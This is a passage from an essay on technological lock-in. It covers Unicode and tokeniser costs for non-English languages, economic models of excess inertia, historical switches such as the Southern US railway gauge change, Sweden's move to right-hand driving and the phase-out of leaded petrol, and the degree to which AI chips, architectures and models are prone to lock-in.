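Han unification was also meant to save space. Two bytes allow only 65,536 code points, and separate sets for each language could have used up most of them. Unicode expanded to 1,114,112 code points in 1996, which removed the need to economise, but the consortium could not undo unification without leaving existing text ambiguous and breaking searches. Unification has therefore outlasted one of its main reasons, although language settings hide most of the problems it causes and nobody has quantified the harm.

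Unicode has since made permanence a rule. In 1996 it moved thousands of Korean syllables to new code points, which made older Korean text unreadable in new software. The consortium then promised never to move or remove an assigned character. It does not correct official names either, so the name of U+FE18 still ends in the misspelling "BRAKCET". This deliberate lock-in means that files written today should stay readable. It also does little harm, because Unicode had assigned only about 160,000 characters by 2025 and has room to add a better character next to a bad one.

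### From bytes to tokens

Large language models inherited these bytes. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into units called tokens, which may be whole words or fragments, and gives the model a number for each. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) describes byte-level byte-pair encoding as the standard method. This method starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, whereas starting with every Unicode character would require over 130,000 units.

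The developers run the method on a large collection of text. It repeatedly joins the most common pair of neighbouring units into a new unit until it has, say, 100,000 units. If most of the text is English, common English words soon become single tokens, while text in a rare script may stay split into pieces smaller than a letter.

*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compared token counts for the same 2,000 sentences in 200 languages. GPT-4's tokeniser needed about 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English, 3 times as many for Arabic and 15 times as many for Shan. One Shan word for "you", written as a consonant with three marks, takes up 12 bytes and became 9 tokens, while the English word was a single token.

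Companies often charge by the token, so the cost of a request rose in proportion to its token count. Longer sequences also take more time to process, and a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. Petrov and colleagues found that dividing the vocabulary more fairly among languages would make little difference to English, since English text would need only 10 percent more tokens with a third of GPT-4's vocabulary.

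Newer tokenisers have reduced the gap for many languages. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) repeated the comparison for Indian languages in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*. The table shows how many tokens each tokeniser needs for every token it needs in English. Sarvam is an Indian developer.

| Language | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 2.81 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
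| Bengali | 5.90 | 2.03 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 3.07 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.58 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 6.44 | 13.72 | 1.81 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.81 | 1.78 |

GPT-4o's tokeniser has twice as many units as GPT-4's and encodes Hindi much more efficiently, but Santali slightly less efficiently. Typing Hindi in Latin letters instead of its own script cut the number of tokens by 60 percent with GPT-4's tokeniser but adds 8 percent with GPT-4o's, so Hindi speakers no longer save money by switching scripts.

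Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer service bot handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost about 57,000 rupees in English, 89,000 in Hindi and 284,000 in Odia. These figures rest on assumed chat lengths and November 2026 prices. The choice of supplier affects the cost more than the language does, since the same bot would cost about 5,000 rupees in Odia on Sarvam's larger model. The researchers have developed their own tokeniser, so they have a stake in the problem, but they published their code and counts.

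The figures for Hindi and Mizo suggest that ASCII is no longer the main cause of the gap. Hindi letters take three bytes each, yet Hindi now does better than Mizo, which uses the Latin alphabet but has little text on the web. A tokeniser can make up for long byte sequences if its developers train it on enough text in the language.

Developers often reuse tokenisers, because a model learns what each token number means and a new numbering generally requires more training. OpenAI's software still assigns GPT-4o's tokeniser to GPT-5, and DeepSeek's V4 models use the same vocabulary as V3. But OpenAI replaced GPT-4's tokeniser within fourteen months of releasing that model. Users didn't have to convert anything, because they send ordinary text and the company converts it to tokens.

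### Models that read bytes

Some models have no learned vocabulary and read UTF-8 bytes directly. This removes the tokeniser's bias toward English, but the decision to give English letters the shortest codes in UTF-8 still affects these models directly. In Petrov and colleagues' tests of one such model, ByT5, Shan text was 3.9 times as long as English and Burmese text 3.5 times. *Between words and characters* (2021) argues that bytes are not neutral, and that using them means adopting "a fixed, predefined, and standardized tokenization scheme".

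Researchers are trying to remove that effect without giving up UTF-8 for stored text. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (late 2024) groups bytes into patches of varying length and starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict, so it can process a predictable three-byte letter in one step. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) proposes switching between UTF-8 and UTF-16, which encodes क in two bytes instead of three. Others keep the tokeniser but train it differently. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) chooses each new unit to shorten sequences in whichever language currently has the longest ones, much as Petrov and colleagues had suggested.

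Equal token counts would not make models equally good in every language. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested more than 50 models in 30 languages and found that translation quality closely followed a language's share of web text. In the web collection they used to measure that share, English makes up about 41 percent and Fijian about 0.0001 percent. But the penalty for languages with little text has been shrinking with successive models.

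## How past lock-ins were ended

Existing English-language files still worked in UTF-8, so each user could switch independently and the encoding spread without a deadline. When a new standard was incompatible with the old one, some groups switched on an agreed day. Others linked the two systems with converters, ran both for decades, or stopped using the old one because governments banned it.

### Why nobody moves first

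In 1985 the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner described what they called excess inertia, in which people stay with an old standard even though they would all gain by moving to a new one. Arthur's payoffs can illustrate this if we assume that people can switch technologies and that each person's payoff depends on how many others use the same one. Suppose 201 S-types, who naturally prefer B, all use A. Each gets 8 from A itself and 0.1 for each of the 200 other users, or 28 in total. If they all moved to B, each would get 10 + 20 = 30. But the first to move would get only 10, and no one gains by moving until more than 90 of the other 200 have moved.

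The inertia is excessive only if the gain from switching would cover the cost. If new equipment and training cost each person 3, they should all stay with A, because moving together would gain each of them only 2.

Farrell and Saloner found that uncertainty about what others want can keep people on an old standard even when they would all prefer a new one. If everyone knows that the others prefer the new standard, the first person can switch knowing the rest will follow, because anyone left alone on the old one would be worse off. Someone who is unsure of the others may be willing to join a switch but not to start one. Talking helps when everyone wants to switch, but it can strengthen inertia when some people prefer the old standard. In 1986 Farrell and Saloner described the opposite problem, excess momentum, in which newcomers rush to a new technology and strand the people who depend on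 the old one.

Suppose a gateway, or converter, gives the users of each technology some share of the benefit they would get if the other technology's users switched to theirs. The first person to move to B then gets 10 plus that share of 20, which exceeds 28 only if the share is more than nine tenths.

| Share of the benefit the gateway passes on | 0% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others who must move before moving pays | more than 90 | more than 80 | more than 50 | none |
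| Payoff to the last person left on A | 8 | 18 | 24 | 27 |

A better gateway makes it easier for users to start switching technologies, but it also gives the remaining users less reason to follow. With a 95 percent gateway, an R-type, who prefers A, would get a payoff of 29 by staying on A after everyone else had left and 28 by following them. The two technologies could then coexist permanently, which would suit everyone as long as the gateway was cheap.

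### The railways of the American South

George Stephenson's coal-tramway gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches spread because he used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for builders in Europe and North America. According to Puffert, a rival team had proposed 5 feet 6 inches for the same line. Other engineers soon chose broader gauges to make room for more powerful locomotives, and later narrower ones so that track could follow sharp curves through mountains. By the 1870s North America had six gauges in widespread use.

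In the 1850s each change of gauge delayed freight by a day while workers moved it between trains. Railways later used steam hoists to lift each car and exchange its wheels. This was quicker, but it required yards full of spare wheel sets, and the mismatched cars damaged the track and risked tipping over on curves. By the early 1880s most of the United States had converted to Stephenson's gauge, but about 70 percent of Southern track was still 5 feet wide.

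*Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how the US South converted 13,000 miles of railway track to a new gauge in 36 hours. Two large lines had already converted on their own, in 1881 and 1885, and showed the others how to do it. In July 1885, railway representatives agreed to convert the following year, and in February 1886 they set the dates as 31 May and 1 June. In the weeks before, the railways prepared the track and altered some of their cars and locomotives. All traffic stopped on the evening of 30 May, and crews moved one rail three inches inwards along each line. The new gauge was half an inch wider than Stephenson's, close enough for the same trains to use both. The share of Southern track compatible with the rest of the country rose from 29 percent in 1885 to 92 percent in 1887.

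Gross estimates that the conversion cost at least $1.2 million, or about $92 a mile. One railway spent 1.6 times as much on converting as its breaks in gauge had directly cost it the year before, so it could expect to recover the money in less than two years.

No Southern railway could have gained much by changing its gauge alone. A line on the edge of the South would only have moved the break in gauge to its other end, and a line in the interior would have cut itself off from its neighbours. But most of the large Southern railways already belonged to a cartel, formed in 1875 to stop price wars. Through it they could agree on a date for the change, and its fixed prices allowed them to recover the cost.

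The cartel's records also show who benefited. A break in gauge added the same cost to a long journey as to a short one, so removing it should have mattered most on short routes. Gross found that the railways' share of traffic on the shorter routes rose from 40 to 56 percent, as freight moved from steamships to rail. Total shipments grew no faster on those routes than on longer ones. The cartel did not cut its prices, so customers got faster service but the railways kept the savings. Gross thinks the change might not have happened when it did or on that scale without either collusion or mergers. This is plausible but hard to prove, since other American regions had given up their own gauges without this cartel.

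Engineers tend to think that the ideal gauge would be wider than Stephenson's, though today they do not think a wider gauge would be worth the cost of conversion. The South may therefore have given up a slightly better gauge for a more common one. Puffert finds that railways elsewhere have also settled on one of the earliest gauges whenever they have unified. Southern railways stopped using a different gauge from their neighbors, but history still shaped their choice, because the most attractive standard to join was the one that most other railways had inherited.

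### Sweden changes sides

Swedes had driven on the left since 1734, but their neighbours in Norway and Finland drove on the right. Most Swedish cars also had the steering wheel on the left, so drivers had a poor view of oncoming traffic when they overtook. In a 1955 referendum, 83 percent of voters chose to stay on the left, but Parliament decided in 1963 to switch to the right.

A government commission spent four years preparing Sweden's switch to driving on the right. Workers changed about 360,000 road signs, and a publicity campaign taught people the new rules. On Sunday 3 September 1967, the authorities kept most private traffic off the roads from 1:00 a.m. At 4:50, the remaining vehicles stopped and moved to the right side, and at 5:00 they drove on.

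Sweden's switch to driving on the right cost about 628 million kronor, or 80 kronor per person. This included rebuilding and replacing buses, whose doors opened on the wrong side. Stockholm closed most of its remaining tram lines rather than adapt them. The number of cars had roughly tripled since the referendum, to nearly 2 million, but most needed little alteration because their steering wheels were already placed for driving on the right.

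Road deaths in Sweden fell from 1,313 in 1966 to 1,077 in 1967, then returned to about their old level within two years. People probably drove more carefully for a while, so the drop is not good evidence that driving on the right was safer. Most voters had said they did not want to switch, so Sweden was not a pure case of excess inertia. The government overruled them and paid for much of the disruption. Once the switch took effect, the government hardly needed to enforce it, because anyone who kept to the left would have faced oncoming traffic.

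### Joining direct and alternating current

Electricity companies could use converters to connect incompatible systems, an option Sweden did not have when it changed the side of the road on which people drove. By 1890 Edison's direct current supplied many city centres. Alternating current could be sent farther, but its early motors were hard to start under a heavy load, so trams and lifts continued to use direct current. Without converters, a city that wanted long-distance power would have had to replace wires and motors that still worked.

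The rotary converter, invented in the late 1880s, converted alternating current to direct current. It let a company build one large alternating-current station outside a city and turn its small old stations into substations that fed the existing direct-current network. David and Bunn (1991), in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, the French version of a 1988 paper, stress the converter's influence on the spread of alternating current in America between 1890 and 1910 and on the displacement of direct current.

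The converter helped by letting companies change how they generated power without changing their customers' equipment. This made it less risky to build for alternating current, and each new station made the rest of the system easier to expand.

The same converters also let direct-current networks in the streets stay in use for much longer. Even the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls, a showpiece for alternating current, sold much of its early output to customers who converted it to direct current. Physics Today's *Transforming the electric infrastructure* mentions about 2,000 customers in New York still using remnants of Edison's system early this century. Consolidated Edison, the city's electricity company, ended the service in November 2007, 125 years after Edison started it. The converter quickly ended the contest over how to build new systems, but it removed any urgency about replacing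 the old ones.

### The ban on leaded petrol

In 1921, engineers at General Motors discovered that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol prevented "knocking", in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment and damages the engine. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and the following year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl company to sell the additive. That October, five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil laboratory. Ethyl suspended sales, but in 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban. For the next four decades, much of the research on the additive's safety came from Robert Kehoe, an industry-funded scientist who maintained that ordinary exposure was harmless.

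Carmakers designed engines that needed higher-octane petrol, and refiners came to rely on lead as the cheapest way to make it. The people who breathed the exhaust had no part in these decisions. Excess inertia describes leaded petrol poorly, because its makers and sellers did not want to give it up. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans typically carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies, and the industry attacked his findings.

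Catalytic converters weakened the leaded petrol industry's position. Carmakers adopted them to meet the pollution limits in the Clean Air Act of 1970, and lead ruins them. From July 1974 the government required large American filling stations to offer unleaded petrol, and from the 1975 model year most new cars needed it. Those cars had tank openings too narrow for the nozzles on leaded pumps. Older cars could still use leaded petrol, so drivers did not all have to switch at once, and the number of cars using lead fell as people scrapped the older ones.

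The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also limited how much lead refiners could add to the remaining leaded petrol. Ethyl and other manufacturers sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the rules in 1976. In the 1980s the EPA let refiners trade their lead allowances, so those who found it expensive to adapt could pay others to cut lead first. It then lowered the limit from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1 over about a year, ending in January 1986. The United States banned leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles in 1996, 73 years after it went on sale.

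The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 percent between national surveys in 1976–80 and 1988–91. Food companies also stopped sealing cans with lead during this period, so removing lead from petrol does not explain the whole fall. But the fall was so large that the decades of delay are hard to defend.

More than 100 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign against it. Innospec, which made the lead additive, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep selling it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

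### The internet's two protocols

Nobody has the authority to ban Internet Protocol version 4 (IPv4), the older of the internet's two addressing systems, the way governments could ban leaded petrol. IPv4 addresses have 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Version 6 (IPv6) addresses have 128 bits, which allows enough for any foreseeable number of devices.

On 1 January 1983 the ARPANET, the American research network that grew into the internet, replaced its previous protocol with IPv4 in a coordinated switch. The network connected only a few hundred computers at the time.

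By 1990 engineers had begun to worry that IPv4 addresses would run out. *The Hidden Standards War* (Kuerbis and Mueller, 2019) describes how the engineers chose a replacement. In 1993, participants in a session of the internet's main standards body declared it unacceptable to let the market decide. In early 1995 the leading design was still described as able to work with IPv4. But IPv4 packets have no room for a 128-bit address, so a computer that uses only IPv4 cannot reply to a machine that has only a 128-bit address, and the designers gave up on compatibility.

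IPv6's designers planned for everyone to run both IPv4 and IPv6 until nobody needed IPv4, an arrangement called dual stack. This might have worked on the small network of 1994. By 1998, when the OECD says IPv6 became available, too many people depended on IPv4 to abandon it. A company that ran both had to pay for extra equipment, training and security rules. It still needed an IPv4 address for every machine, so running both did not relieve the address shortage that IPv6 was meant to solve. Companies that did nothing could still reach everyone, because those that adopted IPv6 paid to stay compatible with IPv4.

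Network address translation, a different kind of gateway, had also eased the shortage by letting all the devices in a home, or thousands of a provider's customers, share one IPv4 address. Organisations with spare addresses also began selling them. Like Japan's frequency converters, these measures reduced the pressure to change. *The Curse of Incompatible (Network) Technologies and the Role of Gateways* applies a model much like the one above to IPv4 and IPv6. It treats them as almost equally good technologies, so the main reason to move in the model is that IPv4 addresses become more expensive as they run out.

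That reason affects growing networks most. Kuerbis and Mueller found plenty of early adopters, so moving last was not always best. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), from the organisation that allocates addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, explains that older providers wanted to get their money's worth from IPv4 equipment. New providers, such as the Indian mobile network Reliance Jio, could save money by building mainly for IPv6.

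Estimates of IPv6 use vary with what people measure. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users reaching it over IPv6 first passed 50 percent on 28 March 2026. National figures range from 73 percent in France to 4 percent in Egypt, with Spain at 10 percent. APNIC, which weights its results by each country's number of internet users, puts the world figure at 42 percent. In April the network engineer Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objected that IPv6 made up only about 10 percent of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle. His figure probably understates household use, because much of the video people watch comes from copies inside their providers' networks and doesn't cross an exchange, but it shows that IPv4 still carries a great deal of traffic.

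APNIC's measurements of IPv6 use began at 0.3 percent of users in late 2011, according to CircleID (2018). The share has since risen by about 3 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would reach 90 percent in the early 2040s. Companies would still need IPv4 to serve the other 10 percent. In the 2020 version of their study, Kuerbis and Mueller expected a "mixed world" of both protocols for the foreseeable future. Most users notice nothing, so the burden of keeping IPv4 falls largely on network operators, who have to maintain two systems and the translators between them.

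### What made escape possible

The table compares the conditions under which people left, or have tried to leave, each of these lock-ins.

| Old choice | How long it lasted | Deadline | Who coordinated | What softened the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-foot gauge in the South | about 55 years | one date | a cartel | fixed freight prices |
| Driving on the left in Sweden | 233 years | one date | the government | public money for buses |
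| Direct current in New York | 125 years | none for most of that time | the power company | converters |
| Leaded petrol in America | 73 years | in stages | the government | tradable allowances |
| IPv4 | 43 years so far | none | nobody | address sharing |

Lock-ins were easier to end when people could see what they would gain by switching. Southern railways could count the cost of every hoist and idle car, whereas a household that gets IPv6 sees the same websites as before. The harm from lead in gasoline was invisible until scientists measured it, and even then their evidence had less immediate effect than the damage lead did to catalytic converters. Measuring a gain can make it more visible, but those who profit from the old choice may fund their own measurements.

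A small installed base helped the ARPANET change protocols, but it is not essential to ending a lock-in. Sweden switched to driving on the right when it had three times as many cars as when its voters rejected the change, and Ontario converted a large electrical grid to a new frequency. How much of the base people had to alter mattered more than its size. Later generations cannot choose how much old equipment they inherit, but they can stop adding to it. The United States did this when its new cars began to need unleaded petrol, and Britain did it by not replacing its old coal plants with new ones.

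Deadlines worked when people believed that everyone else would meet them. The Southern railways had promised one another to change gauge, and Swedish drivers had no safe alternative to switching sides of the road together. American agencies missed their 1992 deadline for metric units because the law let firms object that converting would cost too much. A deadline therefore needs a coordinator who can enforce it, and creating one means deciding who should have that power. The Sherman Act of 1890 made cartels like the Southern railways' illegal, which protected customers but also removed one way for competitors to organise a change.

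Compensation can help end a lock-in or prolong it. It reduced resistance where the public or a whole industry shared the cost, but the compensation due to the owners of Britain's coal wagons helped keep the wagons in service. Later legislatures can generally change who pays, set dates for the change, and fund converters.

Lock-ins were easier to end when a workable alternative already existed. Railways in the American South could adopt the gauge already used across most of the continent, and Sweden could copy its neighbours by driving on the right. Unleaded petrol had always been possible, and refiners had other ways to prevent knocking. IPv6, however, had to be invented, and its designers could not make it compatible with IPv4 because IPv4 had not been designed to allow for that. Vint Cerf, who helped design IPv4, has said he chose 32-bit addresses for what he thought was an experiment.

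## Whether AI is more or less prone to lock-in than physical infrastructure

An AI service such as a chatbot depends on several layers of technology, from the model that writes the answers to the power plant that supplies the electricity. People replace some layers within weeks and others only after decades, so whether AI is more or less prone to lock-in than railways and grids depends on the layer. The table gives typical lifetimes, or the age in 2026 of things still in use.

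| Layer | Example | Lifetime or age |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model | whichever scores highest on a broad set of tests | about 7 weeks |
| Application | ChatGPT | nearly 4 years so far |
| Chips | Nvidia's H100 | 5–6 years in company accounts |
| Model architecture | the transformer | 9 years so far |
| Chip software | Nvidia's CUDA | 19 years so far |
| Data centre | the building | 20–30 years |
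| Power plant | gas-fired | about 40 years |

These figures measure persistence, which can occur without lock-in. A gas plant lasts because it is durable, and the transformer may have lasted because nobody has found anything better.

### Power plants, data centres and chips

In August 2025 Louisiana's utility regulators approved three gas plants totalling about 2.3 gigawatts (GW), mainly to supply a data centre that Meta is building in the state. Meta's contract runs for 15 years, but the plants could run for 40. Running at 60 percent of capacity and emitting 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, they would release about 4.8 million tonnes a year. That comes to 72 million tonnes during the contract and another 120 million if they stay open for the full 40 years. In January 2026 Meta announced agreements to support up to 6.6 GW of nuclear power by 2035, from existing plants and new reactors.

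The gas plants are a straightforward case of carbon lock-in, but they do not lock anyone into a particular kind of AI, because every chip and model can run on the same electricity.

A data centre is more closely tied to the hardware inside it. An ordinary rack of servers draws roughly 10 kilowatts, while a rack of the Blackwell chips that Nvidia announced in 2024 draws about 120 and needs liquid cooling. An older building may therefore need new pipes and power lines to house them. This is an example of technical interrelatedness, but the same company often controls both the building and the chips, so it can change them together.

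Chips wear out or become outdated much sooner than most physical infrastructure. The large cloud companies usually write them off over five or six years. Owners may keep old chips running after better ones appear, but Puffert called this kind of path dependence trivial.

### The hardware lottery

Chips could cause a more lasting lock-in through the kinds of calculation they do well. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) used the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

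Hooker's main example is the neural network, the type of program behind today's AI. Researchers had invented most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but deep neural networks won wide acceptance only about three decades later. Training a neural network mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors were bad at this because they handled instructions one after another and repeatedly fetched data from memory. Graphics chips (GPUs), designed for video games, could do many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began using them for neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

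Once an idea fits the chips, its lead can grow in the following way:

1. The idea runs fast on chips that researchers already have, so they get good results with it.
2. More researchers work on it and write software for it.
3. Companies build products on it, which gives chip makers a predictable market.
4. Chip makers design their next chips for the calculations it needs.
5. Other ideas run comparatively badly on the new chips, so fewer researchers try them.

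According to Hooker, a new chip took two to three years to develop, cost $30 million to $80 million, and was worth making only if people would need it for more than three years. A company that starts designing a chip in late 2026 might therefore start selling it in 2029 and need customers for it until at least 2032. That gives the company good reason to be cautious, and it will design the chip for calculations it expects to still be widely used then.

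Capsule networks show how existing hardware can disadvantage a new AI design. They were meant to improve on standard image-recognition networks, which were poor at recognising objects from unfamiliar angles. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips, because they needed operations other than matrix multiplication.

Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have succeeded on different chips, and Hooker concedes that this kind of question is hard to answer. Neural networks did escape lock-in, overtaking approaches that had much better support, but this took decades and depended on a chip designed for another purpose.

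### The transformer's advantage

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translating languages, suited GPUs from the start. Earlier language models processed a sentence one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer compares the words, or tokens, with one another directly, and during training it can do these comparisons all at once, as large matrix multiplications.

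Researchers then adapted other kinds of data to the transformer. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) describes how the Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. The model needed far more training data than older convolutional networks, which are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Seol, an independent researcher, calls this reliance on the transformer a monoculture, in which a weakness in one design could affect systems for language, images and sound at once. Seol's argument that the brain's varied structure is a better model for AI is much more speculative, and Seol accepts that the hardware lottery does not prove the alternatives superior.

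Skills and software add to the advantage. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) argues that it is very hard to switch to a different approach to machine learning, because anyone developing one must do without the established programming tools, the intuitions researchers have built up about neural networks, and the interest of colleagues. Each year of work on neural networks also makes the next year's work easier, while the alternatives do not advance. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) describes similar pressures throughout science, where reviewers trained in an established method judge proposals to replace it.

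Fishman and Hancox-Li's best evidence comes from image recognition. Transformers had overtaken convolutional networks, but the older networks became competitive again on large image datasets when researchers gave them some of the same engineering improvements. Part of the transformer's lead had come from the effort people put into it. The result also suggests that choosing the transformer did little harm in this case, because the two designs ended up about equally good.

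Nobody has tried most other AI designs on anything like the scale of the dominant one. Fishman and Hancox-Li say that the only way to find out whether they would be better is to invest as much in them. It is also uncertain whether other reactor designs would have been better than the light-water reactor, because most of them were never tried on a similar scale either.

### CUDA and rival chips

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 so that programmers could use its GPUs for calculations other than graphics. CUDA officially runs only on Nvidia's chips. Researchers used it for neural networks and wrote libraries that later researchers relied on, so a rival chip can be less useful even if it is faster or cheaper.

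*Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) describes how EPIC, a 1990s processor design, failed partly for this reason. EPIC required a new set of basic instructions, which disrupted the huge stock of software written for Intel's existing x86 processors, and customers resisted it. It also depended on programming tools that were not ready, and it did not perform as well as its makers had promised.

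Customers for AI chips are much more concentrated than customers for physical infrastructure. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on Nvidia chips and could do the same work on rival chips for 20 percent less. It would save $2 billion, enough to pay 2,000 engineers $1 million each to rewrite its programs. A university group that spends $100,000 would save $20,000, which would not pay for one programmer. Small users are therefore much more locked in to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, than large ones.

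The largest companies have moved some of their work off CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and leading models do not depend on it. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs. Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia, and in October 2025 it announced a deal for up to a million TPUs.

Many smaller users have a gateway in PyTorch, a free toolkit that can pass their programs' calculations to CUDA or to the software for other chips. PyTorch works best for common calculations. Someone testing an unusual idea often has to write new low-level code, and will probably find the most help for writing it in CUDA. AI tools that translate code, as Claude did for Bun, may reduce this effort.

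Rival chips do less to counter the hardware lottery, since TPUs are also built around matrix multiplication. Yazdanbakhsh, who works at Google DeepMind, warns that specialised chips may narrow the range of workable ideas too early. But he points out that chips designed for the transformers of 2020 could soon be outdated if newer models work differently, which gives chip makers a reason to keep their designs flexible.

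### How quickly leading models change

The best evidence against lock-in is how briefly most models lead in ability. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a typical lead lasting about seven weeks.

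This count overstates how open the contest is. In Epoch AI's table, most of the new leaders between August 2025 and April 2026 came from OpenAI, which repeatedly overtook its own models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for about three weeks. Some changes in the lead were also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9, with a range of 155.4 to 165.5, and its successor, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.3, which is within that range. Another Epoch AI page shows that every leader since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average.

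Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a better test of whether users could leave. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, May 2026) estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months, so open models do not seem to be catching up. But a customer who gave up closed models would not fall far behind. Someone who has downloaded a model can also keep using it after its maker withdraws it.

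In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, 11 percent of teams building on language models had changed supplier in the previous year. Another 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier.

Part of the reason may be the cost of testing. Many suppliers accept requests in the same format as OpenAI, so redirecting them to a different model can take minutes. But models respond differently to the same instructions, so a company has to check that its product still works. Suppose it spends $10,000 a month on a model, a rival would cost 30 percent less, and the checking takes $30,000 of staff time. The company would need ten months to recover the cost of checking, and by then the lead may have changed six times. It could reasonably wait for its current supplier to catch up.

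Short leads also give AI companies a reason to tie customers to something other than the model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card were at most a year behind the best. It concluded that AI companies would have to keep improving their models or compete on other services, such as better integrations with customers' software. If a customer's records and working methods come to depend on one supplier's application, the customer may find the application much harder to replace than the model.

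### Hybrid models

Almost all the models in Epoch AI's ranking descend from the transformer, so their rapid turnover is little evidence of how easily the architecture could change. One strong reason to change it is that a transformer compares tokens with one another, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, instead keeps a running summary of fixed size. A text ten times as long then takes only about ten times the work, though the summary can lose details that a transformer could look up.

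Several companies now combine transformer layers with Mamba or similar layers. IBM's Granite 4.0, released in October 2025, includes models with nine Mamba layers for every transformer layer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, released in February 2026, uses a method related to Mamba's in three quarters of its layers. Qwen 3.5 scored 147 on Epoch AI's index, about 9 points below the best model at the time. Epoch AI puts the average gap for open models this year at 8 points, so the hybrid design has no obvious effect on ability.

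MiniMax, a Chinese developer, used a hybrid for its M1 model in June 2025 but returned to ordinary transformer layers for M2 in October. Its engineers said that hybrids had done worse on complicated reasoning, a weakness that showed up only in larger models, and that the software for training and running hybrids was less mature. The reasoning weakness concerns the merits of the design, while the immature software is what the hardware lottery would predict.

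Mamba also had to be adapted to GPUs. In 2024 Dao and Gu published Mamba-2, which does more of the calculation as matrix multiplication and runs several times faster on GPUs. The companies that use hybrids have therefore begun to change the transformer while still relying on matrix multiplication, the kind of calculation that favoured it. Outsiders cannot tell how far this change has gone, because the makers of the leading closed models do not publish their designs.

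### Losing the skill to go back

Lock-in can also develop among the people who use AI, whichever model they choose. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, considers people who can either check an AI system's work or accept it unchecked. Accepting it is faster, so when most people do, those who check fall behind and feel pressure to stop. Everyone might prefer that everyone checked, but each person gains by not checking. Hila calls this outcome delegation lock-in.

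Hila adapts Arthur's model to describe it. The payoff from delegating is

U = P(n) ÷ C + r × n,

where P is the quality of the work, C is the effort it takes, n is the number of people delegating, and r is what each of them adds to the benefit of doing as others do. In Arthur's model the basic payoff from a technology stays the same as more people adopt it. Hila assumes that quality eventually falls, because unnoticed errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the results.

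Delegating can become more attractive even as the work gets worse. In a made-up example, C is 0.5 and r is 0.1. If nobody else delegates and quality is 8, the payoff is 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16. If 100 people delegate and quality has dropped to 5, the payoff is 5 ÷ 0.5 + 0.1 × 100 = 20.

Hila offers no data, but there is some evidence that skills can fade. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to look for growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, may explain some of the drop.

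Lock-in would get worse over time if people who stop checking AI output lose the skill they would need to go back. QWERTY typists, by contrast, kept the skill that the standard required. A closer precedent is agencies with old COBOL systems, whose experts are retiring. To preserve skills, a hospital can have its doctors do some examinations without AI, just as pilots practise flying by hand. Hila also describes two better outcomes, in which either a minority of careful users keeps checking or employers and public bodies require it.

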